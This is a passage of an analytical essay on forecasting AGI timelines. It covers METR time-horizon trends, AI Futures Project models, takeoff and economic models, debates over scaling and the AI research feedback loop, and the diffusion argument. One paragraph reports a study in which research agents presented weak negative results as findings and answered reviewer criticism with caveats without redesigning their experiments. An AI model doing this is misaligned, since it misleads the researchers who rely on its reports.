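| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Implied horizon in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | 62 hours |
| 4 months | May 2027 | 40 hours |
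| 196 days | February 2028 | 25 hours |

The last column can be compared with a later result. On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models including GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The four-month row implies a 40-hour week. Starting from 40 hours in September and using the new doubling time gives April 2027. A single result on a changed set of tasks does not settle the growth rate, but it is evidence against the slowest row.

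The forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. Lowering the 12-hour start by that much would delay the date for tasks lasting a working month by only four to nine weeks. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, gives a doubling time of 129 days if the trend starts in 2023. Including that one earlier year would move the fastest date in the table from January to June 2027.

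METR's choice of tasks can also change the trend. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made measured progress faster, even though the models were the same.

### Why a month-long task is not AGI

A system with a 167-hour horizon would succeed at about half of METR's month-long tasks, but its success rate could vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks near its own horizon length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who did not know in advance which tasks the system would reliably complete would have to check all its work.

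Requiring 80% success makes the date about a year later than the corresponding one in the table. In May 2026, METR published a three-hour 80% horizon for the Mythos preview, which is 5.7 doublings short of a working month. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2028. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did the same calculation with 170-day doublings and found that the date was then four years away.

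The tasks are also unusually well defined. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee might need much less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software, it needs 6.6 extra doublings to reach the same length, which would take more than two years at four months each.

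Until the November update, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The 12-hour starting point was close to that limit, and the target was ten times that limit. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

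Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such charts are badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. METR-style horizons inferred from a general index of AI ability are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

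METR had warned of a gap, but not one this large. A gap that stays the same size delays the predicted date but does not stop the trend. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon at this lower success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's slow growth is in the 80% horizon. Agents' ability to complete longer tasks some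 of the time may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. If so, METR's finding that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar would not apply to real research. Either way, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's actual research was a few hours in October, not a week.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model combines extrapolation with the effect of AI on AI research. Its first milestone is the automated coder, defined as AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. The model projects *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), estimates how much of it an automated coder needs, and then calculates how automated programming speeds up further research. The project runs the model with many combinations of inputs to get a probability distribution instead of one date.

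At first the project used METR's horizons to set the requirement. This left a lot of room for judgement, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) show in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, had assumed that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of three years. In April he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time, and overall his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

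The project has criticised this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accept that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also say that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and that the two views can give vastly different dates. *AI 2027* used such a curve, and in 2025 a LessWrong commenter objected that it reached a four-hour 80% horizon by the end of that year, when GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. The commenter was right about 2025, but METR measured three hours the following May, so the curve was too fast by months rather than years.

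In August 2026 the project added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift today is *u*₀, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

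*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The wait is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one input.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold 32 instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
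| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

This forecast depends little on the threshold, which was the worst problem with time horizons, but heavily on the present uplift and its growth, both of which are hard to measure. The value of 1.04 is at the bottom of a range that METR found in a study of programmers. METR thought the study underestimated the uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound and suspects that the employees overestimate their uplift. He argues that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate much. This is true if people exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same proportion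 each time, but the exaggeration could also grow if they become more enthusiastic about a new tool.

The project's full forecast goes beyond this simple formula. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. All three use the same program, so the differences come from their inputs and from considerations outside the model. Their dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

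Lifland and his co-authors found it "somewhat encouraging" that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate methods would provide, because useful programming tools raise all three measures at once and each method replaces one part of a model but leaves its other assumptions unchanged. Revenue is also an odd guide to ability. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the leading companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year, and found that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the output of the world economy, and the project gave the calculation limited weight.

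The project changed its forecasts again within three months of the August update. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

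The forecast is now that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters made part of this prediction by keeping the old model and discarding every simulated history that did not match METR's finding. In the remaining histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprising result if the model is sound and only some of its inputs were wrong. If its structure is wrong, there is no particular reason to trust the remaining histories. The forecasters considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached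 no strong conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The new forecast also depends heavily on one report whose evidence is mostly secret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. At the low end, if AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.24 times, which would have been much closer to the model's prediction.

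The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He complains that people are reacting to news they should have accounted for months ago. The size of Lifland's revision supports him, since Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027 even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their use of AI in research all year.

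### Models that include the economy

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, calculates the rate of progress, which extrapolations normally take as given. It extends Cotra's approach by letting AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Its inputs include the speed at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency. Its main output is the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from modest help to full automation and beyond.

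Suppose researchers have four stages of work left before AI can fully replace them, and each stage would take two years without AI. They get no help in the first stage, but AI makes them 1.5 times as fast in the second, twice as fast in the third and four times as fast in the fourth. The stages then take 24, 16, 12 and 6 months, or just under five years instead of eight. If the speed-up never exceeds 1.5, because some research tasks are hard to automate, the total is six years. The first stage takes the same time in both cases, so someone watching it could not tell how quickly the later stages would go.

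Davidson found that under a wide range of assumptions, the real transition could take a few years rather than decades. Sarma and colleagues report that the pace and ceiling of automation affect his results most, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. According to Astral Codex Ten, his inputs also underestimated algorithmic progress, as Cotra's did. Sarma and colleagues still value the model for making the disagreement explicit. Two people who expect very different takeoffs can compare their inputs to see which ones account for the difference.

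GATE, a model Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, connects AI development to the whole economy. One part calculates how much effective compute investors' money buys, a second converts this into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and a third calculates how automation affects output. Higher output leaves more money to invest in compute, so the calculation repeats. The model produces a path for investment, automation and economic growth. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to choose a point on that path, such as the year growth passes 30%.

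The step from compute to automated tasks has the same weakness as biological anchors, because nobody has measured how much compute it takes to automate all the work in an economy. The economic part also depends on how well AI work can substitute for human work, which is uncertain. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks almost for free, and the other 10% are essential and still need people. Even if everybody moves to those tasks, output can rise at most tenfold, and only as fast as people can retrain and change jobs. If firms can mostly do without the human tasks, this limit doesn't apply.

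## Why do people with the same evidence disagree about the date?

Some disagreements about the date of AGI disappear once each side states its definition, but two remain. The first is whether companies can reach AGI by enlarging present models and improving them modestly, or whether they need new ideas. The second is whether the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, will accelerate or whether each round will add less than the one before.

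Sarma and colleagues list a third dispute, over how fast AI spreads through the economy, but that speed affects when AGI has consequences more than when it is invented.

### Are larger versions of present models enough?

The argument for scaling starts from a measured regularity. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

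*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. They found that *b* was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Scaling laws of this kind have held over several orders of magnitude, and people who expect scaling to suffice see no reason in principle why the laws should fail at any particular size. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so a tenfold increase takes less than two years.

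An 11% cut in prediction error is not obviously progress towards AGI, so advocates of scaling also argue that models' abilities have widened as the error has fallen. On a large set of questions from many academic fields, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several models passed 86% by 2024, close to the 90% scored by human experts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, scores rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) notes that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. A single model can also program, answer medical questions and do mathematics, which suggests to advocates of scaling that it has learned something general.

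Abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which would make extrapolation risky. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2023 that attributes many of these jumps to how the tests are scored. Suppose a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step problem rises from 80% to 95%. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the score jumps from 11% to 60%, even though the underlying skill improved steadily.

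The same curve also supports a less optimistic reading, because each equal improvement requires ten times the resources of the last. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. It attributes the boom to existing resources, such as factories making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year and a vast stock of digital text. Companies can draw on such reserves only once. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Text generated by models may replace it, but nobody knows how fully.

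### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026. A child about to pour water onto a tilted plate can picture the spill. LeCun argues that a system trained to continue text has no comparable model of the world to plan with, and no sensory experience from which to build one. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observation, for example from video, and predicts an abstract description of what comes next rather than every word or pixel.

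LeCun disagrees with the AI companies more about how to build human-level AI than about when it will arrive. In 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

Gary Marcus's main complaint about neural networks is that they are unreliable. He has long argued that they fail unpredictably when a case differs from the examples they learned from. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules, as a calculator does. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, written in June 2026, he accepts that recent progress in programming is real but credits it to harnesses and symbolic tools. He thinks pure deep learning has "largely hit a wall". He defines AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do, autonomously, and expects it to require new ideas.

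Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predated the models of 2026. He complained that AI agents could not operate a computer well or remember what people told them. Demis Hassabis has a similar list of unsolved problems, which includes continual learning. According to Tom's Guide, a model can lose track of important details in a long conversation, or solve a hard mathematical problem and then make a basic logical mistake.

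Hassabis and Karpathy largely agree about which abilities are missing, but their dates for AGI differ by years. Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029. They canَ disagree about the date because a forecast also requires an estimate of how long each missing ability will take to develop. Continual learning, for example, might need ten years of research, or a model with very good notes might be able to do without it.

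### Which objections have survived 2026?

LeCun used to argue in lectures that even a low error rate makes long answers unreliable. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of one word in a thousand, a 5,000-word answer would stay correct less than 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a model cannot notice and repair its mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems' recent work in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The first version was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that lets software check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines. A weekly newsletter is a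 weak source for such a large claim, but the other proofs that AI companies announced this autumn also make it hard to believe that these systems cannot sustain a long argument.

The mathematics also gives Marcus some support, because Lean is symbolic software. The memory software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the ARC-AGI-3 games gives him some too, although it mainly preserved the neural network's own reasoning. Sarma and colleagues' account of the scaling position already includes tools and information retrieval. Marcus and the people he criticises therefore now disagree partly about who deserves the credit, which doesn't affect the date.

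The broadest version of LeCun's objection looks weaker too, since Astra needed to plan to succeed at unfamiliar games. The version about physical tasks still holds, because leading models fail at simulated household chores, and a kitchen is much more complex than a small game with fixed rules.

Karpathy's complaint about operating a computer is now the most outdated of his complaints, while the one about continual learning still applies. Reliability is also still a problem. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites OpenAI's figures for its own research between January and July 2026. OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent, a model given twenty such tasks in a row would complete all of them about 5% of the time. Ambiguous instructions or faulty tools may have caused some of the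 failures in OpenAI's figures.

Sarma and colleagues would settle the dispute over scaling by checking whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better on genuinely new problems as well as on published tests. A more concrete test would be a trial of continual learning, in which a developer trains a model with present methods and ten times the compute, then puts it to work for a month in a firm whose procedures are not in its training data. If the model stops repeating its mistakes as quickly as a new employee does, LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy should all move their dates earlier. If the model still makes its first-week mistakes in the fourth week after two such tenfold increases, advocates of scaling should move theirs later. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as "present methods", or each could claim any success as its own.

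### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies' own figures for the feedback loop have risen fast. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution. Naam points out that the same data show no research task that AI completed autonomously.

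In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents still rarely did high-level planning. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

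Human direction matters here because OpenAI's agents still failed most four- to eight-hour tasks in October when they worked alone. Their success also varied by type of work, from 79% of assignments to monitor a training run to 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. The company warned that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

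OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas to people.

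Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks the remaining gap is smaller than it looks. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argues that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks that take a person a few hours, and that models can increasingly handle tasks of that length. This works only if someone can choose the right tasks and combine the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one question, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

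The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on tiny datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and identified many of the faults, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

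Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But some failures were not a matter of taste, since both papers broke the conference's technical requirements. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the problems. More capable models have appeared since, so the study is better evidence of which research skills lag behind than of what agents could do at the end of 2026.

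### Is research actually getting faster?

How fast a company's AI models improve is a more informative measure than how much of its work AI does, because a company could automate more and more work just to maintain its old pace. The most direct evidence of a speed-up is METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. The estimate is 1.9 times on Anthropic's internal index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It also saw no major bottleneck ahead, but was unsure about this.

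Infobae relays METR's reasons to discount its own result. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, at a company whose researchers also use agents heavily, but the comparison is rough because the two series cover different periods and models. Both rates come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

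Outsiders cannot easily find out why the companies differ. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had removed evidence from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR (2026) also judged that a February report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

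Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for the missing data. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 55% of the original time, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a limit at Anthropic, where human review of Claude's code has become the constraint.

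### How strong does the loop have to be?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers turned the dispute into a calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if companies stop adding staff, compute and other outside inputs. It requires

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *r* is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, *e* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

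Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index and put *c* at about 6.5. The condition then holds if *e* exceeds 1/6.5, meaning that each point increases research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

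Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for *e*, so they estimate it from Anthropic's employees, who reported in April that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when any productivity benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the employees exaggerated, so the loop was probably even weaker over that period, but they also think it has been getting stronger.

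A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. With *e* at 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. In a simplified version of the model, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 5.6%, then 3.1% and so on, for a total of about 23%. Each gain from AI is smaller than the last, but together they more than double the original improvement. METR could therefore be right that AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, and Cunningham and colleagues could also be right that the process cannot yet sustain itself.

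The October polls don't settle whether the loop has since crossed the threshold of a 15% productivity gain per point of capability. A rise in productivity from four to twelve times would exceed that threshold if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about seven points in those six months. They would have gained seven points on Epoch's usual trend, which is roughly the cutoff, and fourteen at twice that rate, which would leave the loop well short. The answer therefore depends on a capability gain that outsiders can't measure and a productivity estimate that METR distrusts.

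Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply less than twice as strong. Naam expects diminishing returns, with each increase in AI ability producing a smaller increase in research speed. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The same article describes the opposing view of Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He expects the same combination of persistence and skill to uncover many easy improvements in AI.

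Patel's comparison is plausible for parts of AI research with a quick, clear score, such as making a training program run faster. It fits less well where the hard part is choosing the experiment, which is where the agents in the Kirgis study failed. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow from broad capabilities. A loop might speed up programming and mathematics while leaving judgement, or learning from new experience, almost unchanged. Marcus makes the same point when he says AGI is harder than self-improvement.

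Anthropic's index measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes, so a higher score should not change either side's forecast much. Both sides should instead watch whether algorithmic progress keeps accelerating when the growth of research staff and computing power slows. If it does at several companies, Naam should move his dates earlier. If progress slows in step with the inputs, people who expect the loop to compound should move theirs later. Companies could also run a smaller test now by giving randomly chosen research teams a better model and comparing their results with those of the other teams.

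### From answers to dates

A simple calculation shows how the two disputes combine. Someone who thinks scaling is enough might say AGI is six years of work away at the pace of 2026. Someone who thinks it needs a few new ideas might say twenty years, and someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end might say fifty. The table counts from the end of 2026 and uses three alternative assumptions about how much AI speeds up the work. All the numbers are illustrative.

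| Work left at 2026 pace | No further speed-up | Steady pace, 1.5 times as fast | Pace doubles every year from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | End of 2032 | End of 2030 | Autumn 2029 |
| 20 years | End of 2046 | Spring 2040 | Spring 2031 |
| 50 years | End of 2076 | Spring 2060 | Summer 2032 |

Forecasts for the late 2020s generally assume either that few ideas are missing and AI will help greatly in finding them, or that very little work is left. Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s assume that some ideas are missing and that AI will help only moderately. Later dates assume that many ideas are missing and that AI will help little. Sarma and colleagues give similar ranges: the late 2020s to early 2030s for people who trust scaling, the mid-2030s to 2040s for those who expect targeted innovations, and the 2050s or later for the most sceptical.

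The loop matters more to people who think AGI is far off. The choice of column moves the date by about three years in the first row and by 44 years in the last. Sceptics about scaling should therefore find the loop the more urgent question, unless they also believe that present systems cannot invent the methods that would replace them. For those who do believe this, the right-hand column does not apply however fast AI learns to program, because the remaining work would still proceed at the speed of human researchers.

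## Is AGI a technical milestone or part of a longer social change?

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that if a company built AGI next year, forecasters could resolve their predictions, but other people might have no reason to act differently. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, places AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A month later, they applied this argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

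### An achievement nobody could act on

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war at once. They think no particular level of AI ability matters enough for everyone to notice when a system reaches it, and that a new system changes little until people have built products on it, learned to use them and reorganised their work.

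In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides this process into four stages, one more than Sarma and colleagues do. The first stage produces a method, such as a language model, and the second a product, such as a code editor built on that model. The third is early adoption, when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and the fourth is adaptation, when people come to expect software tailored to each user. Each stage can move only so fast, and the pace of adaptation often depends on collective decisions. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

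Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which depends on what people let it do. A model that can design a drug trial still needs a budget, a laboratory and permission to run one. A declaration of AGI would therefore not mean that people had lost control. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, with regulation where those reasons are too weak.

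Narayanan and Kapoor also object to OpenAI's definition of AGI because outperforming people at most valuable work is a fact about the world, not about a machine. For example, no AI system could replace a medical researcher unless society allowed it to experiment on patients. But a system could have the ability to do the work without having permission, just as a surgeon who moves abroad is no less skilled while she waits for a licence. The same distinction applies in survey questions about "feasibility, not adoption". Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that no laboratory can reproduce the messiness of real work. Even so, a trial in a few dozen randomly chosen firms could show what a system can do there long before the rest of the economy adopted it, so AGI may be easier to observe than they suggest. Their claim that AGI would have little immediate effect is stronger, and it relies mostly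 on historical evidence.

### Why electricity took so long

The economic historian Paul David published the best-known study of electrification in 1990. According to DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, David found that American factories took nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s to reorganise and benefit fully from it.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so owners had to place the machines where the belts could reach. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and layout. They saved some fuel, but the work changed little. In 1900, electricity supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*.

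The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. The new layout required new buildings, new skills and managers who understood its advantages. An owner whose old mill still made money had little reason to replace it.

A new technology also has little effect on national productivity while the industries using it make up a small share of the economy. An article from the IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because few industries used it at first. If an industry produces 2% of a country's output and becomes 10% more productive in a year, national output rises by only 0.2%. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible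 everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity did not surge until the late 1990s.

Factories had to wait for power stations and wiring before they could use electricity, whereas most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs. But offices also have procedures built around older tools, much as factories were built around the shaft and belts. If a lawyer spends an afternoon drafting a contract that then waits nine days for signatures, a model that drafts it in one minute shortens the process by only an afternoon. To save more time, the firm would have to change who signs contracts and why.

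### What has happened in firms so far

In a guide published in September 2025, when they renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. Companies can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

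Those figures are now old. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to accounts published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of all firms in early 2031. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as adoption often does, it would reach half in late 2029. Either would be fast compared with the spread of electricity. But the survey counts a firm as an adopter whether one clerk uses AI to edit emails or a whole department depends on it.

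In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this if firms were adopting AI without reorganizing their work, as factories once installed electric motors but kept their old layouts. The survey is only moderate evidence for that explanation, though, because the 37% includes companies reporting an effect of any size. A company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% of profits would be counted the same way in both years.

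In software, AI's gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several stages of software production, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top estimate, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users for it. Some of the extra work may also have gone into improving existing programs or building internal tools, which would not appear in counts of releases and downloads.

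In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", among the applications of their framework. The claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers fits the evidence well, but the prediction that it won't also assumes that people will still have to check code. Checking limits the pace only as long as people have to do it.

### The disputed effect on young workers

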